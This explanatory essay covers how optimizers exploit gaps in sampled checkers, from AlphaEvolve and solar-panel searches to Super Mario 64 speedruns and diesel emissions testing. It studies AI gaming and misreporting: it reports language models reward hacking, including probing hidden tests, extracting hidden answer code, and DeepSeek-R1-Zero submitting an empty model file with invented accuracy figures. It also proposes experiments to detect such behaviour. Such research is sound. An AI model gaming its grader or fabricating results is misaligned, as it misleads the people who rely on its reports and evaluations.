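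Paul Erdős asked whether every convex polygon has a vertex that is not equally far from four other vertices. In a counterexample, every vertex would be equally far from four others. Computers can seldom confirm that two distances are exactly equal, so the team's checker accepted distances that agreed to high precision. According to Tao, AlphaEvolve promptly put many of the points in almost the same place, where the checker could not distinguish their distances. The flaw was the checker's limited resolution, so a finer grid would not have helped.

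The team changed the score. They fixed the polygon's width, measured how unequal the four distances were and divided the result by the square of the shortest side. If a few points sit side by side, δ apart, their distances from a point 1 away differ only by something on the order of δ², by Pythagoras. Dividing by δ alone would still let an optimizer improve its score by moving the points together, but dividing by δ² cancels that gain. With the new score, AlphaEvolve found polygons in which every vertex has three others at the same distance, but none with four.

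The team blocked a similar trick in a problem about cylinders that all touch one another. The formula for the distance between two lines becomes numerically unstable when they are almost parallel, so the team required all contacts to lie inside a cube with sides of length 100. AlphaEvolve then found an arrangement of seven cylinders with an error of around 10⁻²³, but with eight cylinders the error never fell below 0.003.

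A tolerance is harmless if a theorem guarantees that there is an exact solution close to any approximate one the checker accepts. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve arranged 593 spheres so that they all touch a central sphere, one more than the previous record. The checker allowed tiny overlaps, but the team then proved that an exact arrangement exists close to the approximate one.

### The moving sofa

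The moving sofa problem asks for the largest flat shape that can get around a right-angled corner in a corridor one unit wide. AlphaEvolve proposed a path as a list of positions and rotations. The checker started with a sofa that filled the corridor and removed every part that left the corridor along that path.

If the checker looked only at the listed positions, the optimizer would control the sample points and could pass shapes of any area. A path might list two positions, one in the corridor before the corner and one after it. A strip one unit wide and 100 units long fits both. Its area is 100, while the largest sofa that can make the turn has an area of about 2.22.

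The team therefore gave credit only for the parts of the sofa that they could prove always stayed inside the corridor. Tao presents this as a precaution against "clipping", another name for tunneling, and does not describe AlphaEvolve producing a clipped sofa. For the three-dimensional version, standard software for intersecting solid shapes was too slow, and its errors grew out of control after thousands of cuts. Georgiev and colleagues instead represented the sofa as a cloud of points and smoothed the path so that each movement was very small. They then worked out which small cells stayed inside throughout. The program discards any cell it can't confirm, so its errors only make the sofa smaller.

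AlphaEvolve did well under these rules:

| Corridor | Best sofa known before | AlphaEvolve's sofa |
|---|---|---|
| One right-angled corner | area 2.2195, proved to be the maximum | within 0.02% of that |
| Both a left and a right turn | area 1.6449 | within 1.5% of that |
| Three dimensions, two turns in different planes | volume about 1.770 | volume at least 1.81, probably about 1.84 |

In the last row, the caution lowered the proven volume to about 1.6% below the team's best estimate, but that volume is still larger than the older design's. The small shortfalls in the other two rows may have little to do with the checker, because the team stopped those searches while the sofas might still have been improving.

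Tao adds that letting AlphaEvolve choose its own discretization worked quite well, as long as the score was conservative about the error this might introduce. In one such problem, AlphaEvolve almost immediately found the best function, which was already known to be a bell curve. The checker replaced each proposed function with a step function and scored that instead. Since the step function is itself a legitimate candidate, a coarse grid gives a worse candidate but not a false score.

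### Solar panels made of slivers

Google researchers Brenner, Dorfman and Platt ran into both a missing rule and a sampling gap when they searched for better solar collectors (*Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search*, 2026). Flat panels catch little light when the sun is low, and a three-dimensional structure can do better. The researchers used a language model to write programs that generate such structures from triangular panels. A simulator calculated how much energy each structure would collect in Boston on June 21.

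The simulator samples in both time and space. It calculates the sun's position every six minutes, divides each panel into small cells and traces one ray from the center of each cell towards the sun. If the ray hits another panel, the simulator treats the cell as shaded. It also follows reflected light for one bounce.

The early winners collected about four times as much energy as a flat panel, but some of their panels floated in the air. The score had no rule against this, so the fault wasn't a sampling problem. Google's coding agent, Antigravity, identified the fault and proposed a new test. The test starts from the panels that touch the ground, follows shared corners from panel to panel, and penalizes any structure with panels it can't reach.

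When the team ran the search again, it produced stacks of overlapping panels and slivers less than a millimeter across. The gaps between panels were so small that the simulator missed the solid surfaces. Simulated light passed through one panel to the next, and the simulator counted the same sunlight several times.

Brenner and colleagues attribute this both to the discrete ray tracing and to the simulator's floating-point checks. They don't separate the two causes, which would need different remedies. More rays would help catch slivers that fit between neighboring rays, but not surfaces the program ignores because they lie too close to a ray's starting point. Programs commonly ignore such surfaces to keep a panel from shading itself. The team penalized overlapping panels, which works against either fault because it acts on the design directly. They also had to stop structures from escaping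 the shadows by extending beyond the permitted box.

They turned this experience into a routine:

1. The search proposes structures.
2. The simulator scores them.
3. Antigravity and a human expert look at the winners for violations of physics.
4. Antigravity writes a patch for the simulator or adds a constraint.
5. The search starts again.

After the patches, the results were much more modest. The flat panel's daily energy counts as 1:

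| Structure | Panel area allowed, relative to the flat panel | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| "High table": two walls and a roof | 3 | 1.99 |
| Open cube, designed by people in 2012 | 5 | 2.24 |
| Cavity open to the south, with a divider | 5 | 2.30 |
| "Tilted waffle" | 20 | 2.29 |

With the same panel area, the search beat the human design by 2.9%. The floating panels had appeared to give a much larger gain, so any real improvement would have scored below them until someone changed the rules.

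The routine removes only the exploits that somebody recognizes. Floating panels are easy to spot in a picture, and a fourfold gain looks suspicious. But an exploit that adds 2% to the score of a plausible structure might be mistaken for a real improvement. The paper doesn't mention checking the final designs with an independent simulator, which is one way to look for such errors.

The waffle's score also suggests that the search had not found the best structures its simulator would accept. Any design that uses five times the flat panel's area is also allowed under a limit of twenty times, so the best possible score under the looser limit can't be lower. The lower figure may only reflect a search that stopped early, though Brenner and colleagues interpret it as a hint of a physical ceiling. A longer search might find better structures or more exploits.

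### Gaps with nothing to gain

AlphaEvolve's checker for a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad had a gap, but exploiting it could not raise the score. The task is to place rectangular tiles on an n × n grid so that each row and each column has exactly one uncovered square, using as few tiles as possible. For a grid with 2,025 squares on a side, the minimum is 2,112 tiles, while an easy method needs 4,048.

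Georgiev and colleagues asked for a program that works for every size n, but they scored it only when n was a perfect square, such as 36 or 2,025. AlphaEvolve found programs that are optimal for all perfect squares. The team tested one of these programs on other sizes, and it was optimal for only some of them. Only 45 of the sizes from 1 to 2,025 are perfect squares, so the score left out about 98% of that range.

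The failures lie in a discretization gap, but nothing drove the search towards them. The quality of the tiling for n = 37 had no effect on the score. The program was unreliable at sizes the team hadn't tested, as a program written without an optimizer might be. Scoring other sizes as well would have rewarded programs that handle them.

Tests at limited sizes can also mislead. In a problem about sets of whole numbers, AlphaEvolve seemed to do slightly better than a known rate of growth when it worked with primes around a billion. The team analyzed the construction and concluded that the advantage arose because the sets were relatively small, and would disappear as they grew. The scores were correct at every size they tested, but it would have been a mistake to extend them to all larger sizes.

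For some problems, a gap between sample points can hide a good solution but can't create a false one. Stephen Smale conjectured that a certain inequality for polynomials holds at every suitable point of the plane, so a single point where it fails would disprove the conjecture. The team tested each polynomial on a grid of points. The checker could miss a counterexample between them, but any failure it found would have been real, apart from rounding errors. AlphaEvolve found no counterexample. An optimizer can exploit a sampled check only when the condition must hold everywhere, which is usually the case for safety rules.

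Limits on the candidates can also keep a gap small. In another problem, AlphaEvolve chose polynomials with coefficients of 1 and −1 to keep their maximum size on the unit circle as low as possible. The checker sampled points around the circle, and the team tested the final polynomials on a finer set. They could also have had a guarantee, because a theorem of Sergei Bernstein limits the change in a polynomial of degree n to n times its maximum size per radian. For degree 100 and 31,416 evenly spaced points, the true maximum can't be more than about 1% above the largest sampled value. The bound applies to every polynomial of that degree, so the optimizer can't get around it.

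### Why the cases give no rate

None of this shows how often optimizers exploit sampling gaps. Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for surprising stories, received 90 submissions and published a selection. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) extend the collection to other kinds of machine learning in *AI Finds A Way*, with 26 anecdotes, 16 of them newly documented. They conclude that unexpected behavior is commonplace in modern AI. Their collection supports this in that such behavior appears in many fields and with many methods. But neither collection counts the searches in which nothing odd happened, and both include many kinds of surprise unrelated to sampling.

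The AlphaEvolve work comes closer, because the team reported on every problem they tried, including the failures. But their tally counts how often AlphaEvolve matched or beat earlier results, not how often it exploited a checker. They also closed several gaps before AlphaEvolve could use them, as with the sofa, so a count of the exploits they saw would underestimate how many less careful users would encounter. They may also have given the exploits more attention than the uneventful runs. Any count would also miss exploits that nobody noticed.

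A checker's published error rate doesn't measure how often optimizers exploit its gaps. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of programs that judge robot behavior, warns that training a robot against such a program drives it towards the inputs that the program scores wrongly. The survey discusses two measurements of accuracy, both made on behavior that hadn't been optimized against the checker, and concludes that they overstate how useful the checkers would be in training. Measuring the rate of exploitation properly would require running many searches against the same sampled checker and examining every winner with a stricter checker, including the winners that look ordinary.

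## Do optimizers find the gaps on purpose?

Even a complete count of exploits would leave open how the optimizers arrived at them. When a solution breaks a rule between sample points, at least four things may have happened:

- The solution drifted. It pressed against a limit that the best safe solution also touches, and the sample points let it go a little too far.
- The search stumbled on a gap and kept the result because it scored well.
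- The search widened the gap, by changing whatever sets the time between checks or the speed of the motion.
- The system aimed. It had some internal representation of the checker and chose its behavior by working out what the checker would not examine.

Only aiming is done on purpose in the ordinary sense. Aiming also makes the checker harder to fix, because a system that aims can adapt to new sample points as soon as it learns where they are, without trial and error.

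Existing classifications don't make these distinctions. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) sort exploits into four levels by what the system exploits: surface features such as length, shortcuts in reasoning, the evaluator itself, or the surrounding software. They place the evaluator's blind spots at the third level, where they say the system recognizes that it can manipulate the evaluator. But a random search can land in a blind spot without recognizing this.

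### What each claim needs

Drift is the easiest to establish because it doesn't require knowing how the optimizer works internally. The solution should touch the limit, and the violation should be as deep as expected from the spacing and the curvature, as it was for Yasintus and Wu's spacecraft.

The full record of a search can show that it found an exploit by chance, if the exploit first appears as one random change among many and then spreads because of its score. It is also evidence of chance if the algorithm has nowhere to store a representation of the checker. Sims's evolution of swimming creatures used random variation and selection, so it could not have represented the fact that the simulator used Euler steps.

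An optimizer can widen the gaps between checks without intending to, even when the result looks strategic. Cheney's robots evolved bodies so small that the simulator gave them long time steps. This only required evolution to favor robots that moved farther, and the smaller ones did. Rerunning the search with a fixed time step would show whether small bodies had any other advantage.

Showing that a system aims for the gaps requires evidence that its behavior depends on what it believes about the checker, even when the checker and the scores stay the same. A high score can't show this, so AlphaEvolve and the solar-panel search are hard to classify. A language model wrote their candidate programs and may well have understood sampling, but selection on the score could have produced the same winners.

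### Super Mario 64

Players of Super Mario 64, a 1996 video game, deliberately aimed for gaps between sample points. Carmakers who programmed diesel engines to recognize an emissions test also did this in a sense, but the players published their calculations. The game runs at 30 frames per second, and players measure Mario's speed in distance per frame, according to TASVideos (2019), a site for speedruns made with software tools.

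On the ground and in the air, the game splits each frame's movement into four quarter steps. According to Ukikipedia, the players' encyclopedia, the game tests the position where each step would end for walls, floors and ceilings, and moves Mario there if nothing is in the way. It never tests the space in between. According to Ukikipedia's *Surface* (2023), a wall reacts to positions up to 50 units on either side, so it is in effect 100 units thick.

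This check works well at ordinary speeds. A forward long jump can't exceed 48 units per frame, or 12 per quarter step, so the game would test at least eight points inside a wall that Mario tried to cross.

If a test finds Mario inside the wall, the game pushes him back to 50 units in front of it. To get through from there, he has to land more than 50 units behind it on the next quarter step, which takes a speed of over 100 units per quarter step, or 400 per frame. In the formula for the ball and the wall, w + 2r is 100 units and vh is a quarter of Mario's speed. Whether the ball got through depended on where its flight happened to start, but the game always pushes Mario to the same distance from the wall, so a player doesn't have to rely on chance.

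To reach such speeds, players use the backwards long jump. Each long jump multiplies Mario's speed by 3/2, and Ukikipedia explains that the cap of 48 applies only to forward motion. The game has no cap for backward motion because drag normally slows Mario down during the jump. If a staircase, slope or rising elevator cuts the jump short, drag has too little time to act, and the player can jump again at once. From a backward speed of 16, eight jumps would give 16 × 1.5⁸, or about 410, if drag took nothing away. At 15 jumps a second, that takes about half a second. (The later Shindou release of the game removed this trick.)

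So the check relied on a speed limit that applied to forward but not backward movement. The players widened the gap, as Cheney's robots did, but they also knew why it mattered. In remarks to viewers that Kotaku Australia reprinted, the player pannenkoek said he had used the collision rules for years, both to perform tricks such as passing through two walls at a corner with a speed below 400 and to rule out ideas that could never work. A search that only compares scores would have to try those ideas to rule them out.

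Players used another trick before they understood it. Near the end of one speedrun described on TASVideos, Mario has to punch right beside a wall without hitting it, or he loses all his speed. Earlier runs had managed this, but the new team couldn't repeat the best version. One of its members, Tyler Kehne, then worked out why from the game's collision rules.

The game tests for a punched wall once per frame, at a single point 50 units in front of Mario. Between those tests, Mario's sideways movement brings him against a second, slanted wall, which pushes him away from the first. If he moves fast enough, he is out of range at every test. But if he moves too fast, he goes through the first wall. Kehne calculated both limits for each angle at which Mario could face:

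| Angle from facing the wall directly | Lowest speed | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8° (previous best) | 334.2 | 400.2 |
| 1.6° | 371.7 | 400.2 |
| 1.5° (used in the run) | 393.7 | 400.1 |
| 1.4° | 418.4 | 400.1 |

A smaller angle lets the player put more of the controller's input into gaining speed. The last row is impossible because its minimum speed is higher than its maximum. At 1.5 degrees, the speed range is less than seven units wide, and Mario loses one unit per frame while he punches. Kehne found a way to arrive at 399.3. The work saved one frame, a thirtieth of a second. The players knew about the gap between quarter steps and used that knowledge to stay just outside it, so people can know about a gap without exploiting it.

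The most famous example comes from a video that pannenkoek released in January 2016. In some places very far from the level, the game computes Mario's position as if he were still inside it. Players call these places parallel universes. According to Know Your Meme's *0.5x A Presses / But First We Need to Talk About Parallel Universes*, Mario built up speed for 12 hours to travel between them. The game makes four checks per frame, so he moved four universes at a time to be over a copy of the level at each check. If he had been out of bounds at any check, the game would have cut the movement short. This restriction rules out 93.75% of all possible routes, according to TASVideos, because only every fourth universe is available in each of two directions, which leaves one in sixteen.

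These players were people. Their example shows that it is possible to aim at gaps between sample points, and what the evidence looks like when someone does, but it doesn't show that any optimizing program has done so.

### Language models that exploit graders

Language models provide evidence about a related behavior called reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting its grader instead of doing the task. A grader is whatever scores the model's work, such as a set of software tests or another model.

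METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a post about this in 2025. According to *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, METR found unusually high rates of reward hacking on its own research-engineering tasks. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) cites METR's reports of it in OpenAI's o3 and, in preliminary tests, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had run in the same setup. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR also measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The result was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and more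 than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. METR notes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

Hidden tests are sample points too, and a model that learns which inputs they use could write a program that works only for those inputs. METR describes a model trying to get this information, which already goes beyond finding a gap by accident, but does not describe a model writing a program to fit the tests.

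Thaman measured how often 13 models from 2024 and 2025 took shortcuts in office-like tasks such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up code. Every task had an honest solution. A program flagged exploits in each run's log, such as editing the scoring code, forging an intermediate result or reading an answer from a file the model wasn't supposed to use. Harder variants of the tasks offered the same shortcuts but took more work to solve honestly.

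| Model | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, harder variants |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.6% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.8% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o1 | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3-mini | 7.1% | 13.8% |
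| o4-mini | 8.4% | 15.2% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The two DeepSeek models share an architecture and initial training, but R1-Zero's later training was mostly reinforcement learning. Their later training differs in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate reinforcement learning as the cause. Four measures, including restricting access to files and protecting the scoring code, cut the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, with almost no change in how often models completed the tasks.

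One of Thaman's examples fits the definition of aiming very well. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train a statistical model and report its accuracy. It read the script that checked submissions and found that the script never opened the trained model's file. It then submitted an empty model file along with invented accuracy figures. In its written reasoning, it described this as "prioritizing producing a valid submission given time constraints."

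Among models that show their reasoning, 72% of exploits came with an explicit rationale of this kind. This suggests many were deliberate, but a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what caused its behavior. The other 28% may have been just as deliberate.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI avoided this problem in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) by changing the belief and watching the behavior. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented news articles, memos, academic papers and other documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards completing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. None of the documents described how AI models behave, so neither copy had an example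 to imitate.

Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise. The team ran this on two versions of o3, saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
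| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The task was the same for both copies, so the difference comes from the documents.

The method depends on the opposing preferences. In preliminary experiments, the documents described only one party's preference, and the models assumed everyone else shared it. A model that did what the grader wanted might then have been trying to please the user.

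The team found a similar trend for harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. As training went on, the models increasingly followed the grader's preference over those of users and OpenAI's leadership. The results changed comparatively little when the documents described a conflict between two other parties. In a separate experiment, a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had been trained to exploit graders shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original.

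Højmark and colleagues also summarize evidence from models' internal representations. Anthropic found that its model Claude Fable 5 represents easily exploited environments differently from others. When researchers suppressed its representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward in training.

These studies concern tests and graders in general, and none isolates gaps between sample points. Højmark and colleagues varied what the grader rewarded but not where it checked. Thaman's category for solutions tailored to visible tests comes closest, but it was a leading category for only one of the 13 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

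### Selection or planning?

On one reading, selecting candidates by score explains every case so far in which an optimizer has exploited a gap between sample points. Selection was enough to produce this result in Cheney's robots, so a newer system's use of a language model is no reason to assume that it planned the exploit.

This explanation works less well for R1-Zero's empty file. The benchmark gave each run a single attempt, so there were no scored alternatives to select from. Selection during training may still have given the model a habit of looking for what the checker omits, and the growing effect that Højmark and colleagues measured is consistent with that. But that would explain how a system comes to look for gaps on purpose, so it is compatible with the claim that the system does so.

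The other reading starts from what a model can do with a checker's code. A sampled check is often a short loop with the step size written in it. For the ball of radius 1 cm and the 2 cm wall, with 60 tests a second, a model can calculate that the ball has to fly faster than 2.4 m/s to pass through the wall undetected, and it can choose a starting position that puts the wall between two tests. This is simpler than Kehne's calculation. If a model can work out from a script that nobody will open a file, it can probably also work out that nobody will test the moments between two steps.

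The practical difference is how many attempts each process needs. At 2.5 m/s, only 4% of starting positions get the ball through, so a random search needs about 25 throws on average. The difference grows if the system has to choose starting positions for ten balls at once, each with its own wall. If the score counts how many balls get through, a search can find a working position for each ball in turn, in about 250 throws total. If the score rises only when all ten get through, a random search needs about 10¹⁴ attempts. A system that reads the step size needs one attempt in either case.

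AlphaEvolve and similar searches score enormous numbers of candidates, so selection is a simpler explanation than intent, and it is enough to explain the published cases. The same can't be assumed of agents that can open the checker's files, because such agents have already targeted other flaws on purpose. Experiments are needed to find out whether they also target sampling gaps.

### Experiments that could tell them apart

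A simple first test is to shift every sample point by half a step and rescore the winning solutions. Those that depended on the gaps will mostly fail, while those that exploited a missing rule, like the solar panels that floated in the air, will still pass. The test shows whether a sampling gap was involved, but not how the optimizer found it.

Rerunning the search with the shifted points doesn't show whether the system is aiming for the gaps, either. The new scores reward violations in the new gaps, so violations should appear there whether the search drifts into the gaps, stumbles on them or aims for them. To detect aiming, the experimenter has to withhold the scores, tell the system where the sample points are, and look for violations between those points in its first attempt.

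The test is stronger if some runs include false information about the checker. Suppose a system designs a curve from x = 0 to x = 1 that must never go below zero, and the objective rewards a dip below zero that is 0.08 wide. In half of the runs, the system is told that the checker tests x = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. In the other half, it is told that the checker tests 0.05, 0.15, 0.25 and so on. A dip placed at random fits between two of these points 20% of the time. In 20 attempts, about four would fit by luck, and ten or more would fit only about 0.3% of the time. If the dips shift by half a step between the two groups, the system is using what it was told about the checker. Comparing the groups also guards against mistaking a tendency to place dips at round numbers for use of that information.

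The experimenter could then add real scores. Selection would move the dips towards the true gaps, while belief would keep them in the gaps the system was told about. The number of scored attempts before the dips move would show how strongly the system relies on selection and on belief.

Another test is to let some runs read the checker's code, which reveals the step size, while others can only submit solutions and receive scores. If the runs with access to the code find the gaps in far fewer attempts, they are using it. The step size should be unusual, such as 1/73 of a second, because a language model could guess a common value like 1/60.

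Instructions to a language model must state that the rule applies everywhere, not only at the sample points. Otherwise, the model might reasonably assume that the list of points defines the task. It may also suspect a test if the prompt mentions the checker's sample points for no clear reason. Højmark and colleagues found that models recognized a stated grader preference as a trap and answered accordingly. This is one reason they used documents to instill the beliefs. The same method could give two copies of a model opposite beliefs about where a checker looks.

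A negative result would be convincing only after many runs. If a model exploits the gap in 1% of runs, it takes about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Thaman's results suggest using tasks that can be solved honestly but only with a lot of work. All 13 models had higher exploit rates on the harder variants, including the two that had shown no exploits on the standard tasks.

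## Can random or adaptive sampling hold against an optimizer?

A diesel engine's emissions depend largely on its speed and load, so engineers plot its operation on a map with speed on one axis and load on the other. A laboratory test covers only part of the map, and engine makers know the procedure in advance. They have a reason to tune the engine differently on the rest of the map, because some settings that save fuel produce more nitrogen oxides (NOx), which contribute to smog.

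In 1998 the US government accused seven makers of heavy-duty engines of doing this. According to a 2002 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *United States of America v. Caterpillar, Inc*, the government alleged that from 1987 to 1998 the makers sold engines that changed the timing of fuel injection on the highway but not in the test. This allegedly saved fuel and raised highway NOx emissions to two or three times the limit of 4.0 grams per brake horsepower-hour. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) put the number of engines at 1.3 million.

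The makers settled for $83.4 million in penalties and more than $1 billion in total spending, according to the EPA. They admitted no liability and argued that the rules hadn't clearly prohibited their timing strategies. Because they settled, no court decided whether they had cheated. Their incentive is clearer, since the EPA later estimated that cutting such an engine's emissions from 6.0 g/bhp-hr to a new limit of 2.5 would raise its fuel use by 2.5%, at an average cost of $3,620 over the engine's life.

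### Test points the maker can't predict

The European Stationary Cycle, which Europe introduced in 2000, has 13 fixed test points: idling, plus three speeds at four loads each. A maker could program clean settings around these points and fuel-saving settings between them. To prevent this, certification staff may also request random points, as DieselNet's *European Stationary Cycle (ESC)* explains. The European Union's *Directive 2005/55/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2005) has the testing body choose three extra points for NOx. The tester compares each measurement with a value interpolated from the four surrounding test points:

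1. At the lower of the two surrounding loads, interpolate between the two speeds.
2. Do the same at the higher load.
3. Interpolate between these two results according to the engine's torque.

*Example of Calculation Procedure*, an annex to the directive, works through a point at 1,600 revolutions per minute. The first two steps give 5.73 and 5.38 grams per kilowatt-hour. The point is close to the lower load, so the third step gives 5.71. The engine actually emits 5.88, about 3% more.

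The US version, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Supplemental emission test; test cycle and procedures* (2011), allows 10% above the interpolated value. It also scales up the limits for an engine whose average emissions are below the standard. If the average is half the standard, the limit at an extra point can be 2.2 times the interpolated value, unless a separate cap applies. Engines certified to a NOx limit below 1.5 g/bhp-hr are exempt from the extra points, including those built to the later standard of 0.2.

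Three random points are enough to deter only large dirty regions. If an engine runs dirty over half of the permitted area, at least one of three points chosen uniformly at random will land in the dirty part 87.5% of the time. The chance falls to 27% if the dirty part covers a tenth of the area, and to 3% if it covers a hundredth. A small region may still be worth exploiting, because a long-haul truck can spend most of its working life at a few cruising speeds. Testers could counter this by choosing points according to how often trucks operate at them.

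### The not-to-exceed zone

The 1998 settlements also introduced a limit that applies throughout a region of the map, called the not-to-exceed zone, instead of adding more test points. Inspectors can measure a truck's emissions on the road during ordinary work, and any stretch of at least 30 seconds inside the zone is checked against the limit. A maker can't predict which conditions within the zone the check will cover.

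But the zone leaves out low speeds, as well as torque or power below 30% of the maximum. For many engines, it also leaves out periods when the exhaust is cooler than 250°C. According to DieselNet's *NTE (Not-To-Exceed) Testing*, less than 10% of a typical truck's recorded operation counts toward the test, and driving at low load can produce over half of the truck's NOx in a working day.

*In-Use NOx Emissions and Compliance Evaluation for Modern Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (Posada, Badshah and Rodriguez, 2020) summarizes 160 road tests of US trucks certified to a NOx standard of 0.2 g/bhp-hr. Average emissions were 0.18 g/bhp-hr by the official calculation, but 0.42 over all the driving and about five times the standard in cities.

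This doesn't show that makers sought out the gap, because catalysts that remove NOx work poorly when cold, so a truck can be dirty in city traffic without any special programming. The test gave makers little reason to fix this. Posada and colleagues also compared 11 US trucks with five European trucks certified under rules that count more city driving. Urban emissions per unit of work were almost four times the whole-route average for the US trucks and twice the average for the European ones. This suggests that the test influenced the designs, but the samples are small.

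The EPA has adopted a replacement for engines from model year 2027, described in ICCT's *U.S. Heavy-Duty NOx Standards* (2023). It averages emissions over moving windows of time and sorts the windows into idle and non-idle groups, each with its own limit, so city driving is also counted.

### How many random samples are enough?

Control engineers have calculated how many random test points are needed to limit violations, even if an optimizer tunes the design to those points. Calafiore and Campi introduced this method, the scenario approach, in 2005 and 2006. *The scenario approach for systems and control design* (Campi, Garatti and Prandini, 2009) explains it for convex problems with infinitely many constraints, the semi-infinite programs described earlier. An engineer draws N constraints at random and finds the best design that satisfies them all. The design's violation probability is the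 chance that it breaks another constraint drawn the same way.

Suppose the design has d variables and the engineer wants a violation probability of at most ε. The random draw might be unrepresentative, so the engineer also accepts a small chance β that the guarantee fails. It is then enough to have

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d).

With ten variables, ε = 0.01 and β = one in a million, this comes to about 4,760 samples. A design fixed before the samples are drawn needs only 1,375. If such a design breaks more than 1% of constraints, its chance of passing N random tests is less than 0.99^N, which is below one in a million at N = 1,375.

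This calculation no longer holds when an optimizer chooses the design after the draw. Suppose we draw N + 1 constraints, set one aside at random, and optimize against the other N. The resulting design can violate the one set aside only if including it would have changed the solution. In a convex problem with d variables, at most d constraints can change the solution in this way, so the chance that we set aside one of them is at most d/(N + 1). The average violation probability therefore has the same bound.

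With ten variables and 1,375 samples, that average can be as high as 0.73%. In the worst convex problems, the result for a single draw exceeds 1% about 12% of the time, instead of one time in a million. Each extra variable gives the optimizer another way to fit the design to the sampled constraints.

The simple formula overstates the number of samples needed. Campi and Garatti published an exact condition in 2008, which no general result for convex problems can improve on:

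| Design variables | Samples needed, exact condition | Samples needed, simple formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,375 | 2,964 |
| 10 | about 3,260 | 4,764 |
| 100 | about 15,500 | 22,764 |

With one variable, optimizing takes no more samples than testing a fixed design. Tightening the confidence parameter β takes relatively few extra samples. Under the simple formula, reducing β from one in a million to one in a trillion adds about 2,760 samples, while reducing ε tenfold multiplies the total by ten.

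The number of uncertain inputs doesn't appear in the formula, so the scenario approach avoids the exponential growth that makes grids impractical in several dimensions.

In an example from Campi and colleagues, a controller must cancel noise in a system whose parameters are known only within a range. The problem's three variables are two controller settings and the worst noise level. The team drew 5,206 random versions of the system and found settings that kept the variance of the output at or below 1.16 in all of them. The theorem extends this limit to all but at most 1% of the possible systems, with a one-in-ten-billion chance of being wrong. Settings tuned to the nominal system cancel its noise perfectly, but they produced a variance above 1.16 on another system in the range.

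### Problems that aren't convex

Most of the problems in earlier sections, such as steering around an obstacle, aren't convex. In a nonconvex problem, more than d samples can determine the solution, including samples whose limits the solution doesn't touch. For example, if one sample rules out a shortcut through a narrow passage, the optimizer may return a long detour. The detour may be nowhere near the passage, but without that sample the optimizer would have returned the shortcut.

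Campi, Garatti and Ramponi (2018) therefore calculate the guarantee only after the optimizer has found a solution. *Non-convex scenario optimization* (Garatti and Campi, 2024) gives a sharper version. An engineer solves the problem, then looks for a short list of samples that gives the same solution on its own. One way is to remove samples one at a time, solve again, and leave out each sample whose removal doesn't change the solution. The length of the final list determines the guarantee. With 4,764 samples and β set to one in a million, the 2024 formula limits the violation probability to 0.8% if ten samples determine the solution, 2.1% if 50 do, and 6% if 200 do.

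The engineer can't know before solving whether the guarantee will be useful, unless the problem has enough structure. For non-convex problems in which the uncertainty is a separate term added to the constraints, Gallo, Falsone and colleagues (2026) give guarantees both before and after solving. *A scenario approach for non-convex control design* (2014) allows a non-convex cost and bounds the violation probability over a set of solutions, so the bound holds whichever one the optimizer picks.

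Garatti and Campi's theorem also requires that adding a new sample change the chosen design exactly when that design fails the sample. An exact optimizer with a fixed rule for ties meets this requirement. An evolutionary search may not, because a new sample can eliminate an early candidate and lead the search to a different winner, even if the old winner satisfies the new sample. The theorem therefore doesn't automatically apply to the winner of such a search.

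### What a small violation probability allows

A certificate with ε = 0.01 allows violations 1% of the time, which would be enough for the ball in the first section to pass through the wall. The ball overlaps the wall for 4 milliseconds, or 0.4% of a one-second flight. Even for a single fixed throw, reducing ε to 0.4% with a one-in-a-million chance of error takes about 3,450 random test times. At that speed, 250 evenly spaced tests catch every crossing for certain. Random sampling is therefore a poor choice when time is the only variable to cover and there is a valid speed limit. It is more useful when there are many uncertain inputs and a grid is impossible.

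The percentage also depends on how the engineer draws the samples. Campi and colleagues note that the probabilities can represent how often situations occur or how important the engineer considers them. In the second case, 1% doesn't predict how often the system will fail. If an attacker chooses the input, they can cause even a very rare violation every time.

### Using the same samples again

A large search can beat a random check by luck. Suppose a design breaks the rule 1% of the time, and the checker draws 1,000 new random test times for every candidate. The design passes with probability 0.99^1,000, or about one in 23,000. If the search submits a million variations that break the rule equally often, about 43 will pass. Retesting those 43 at 1,000 new random times each will almost certainly eliminate them all.

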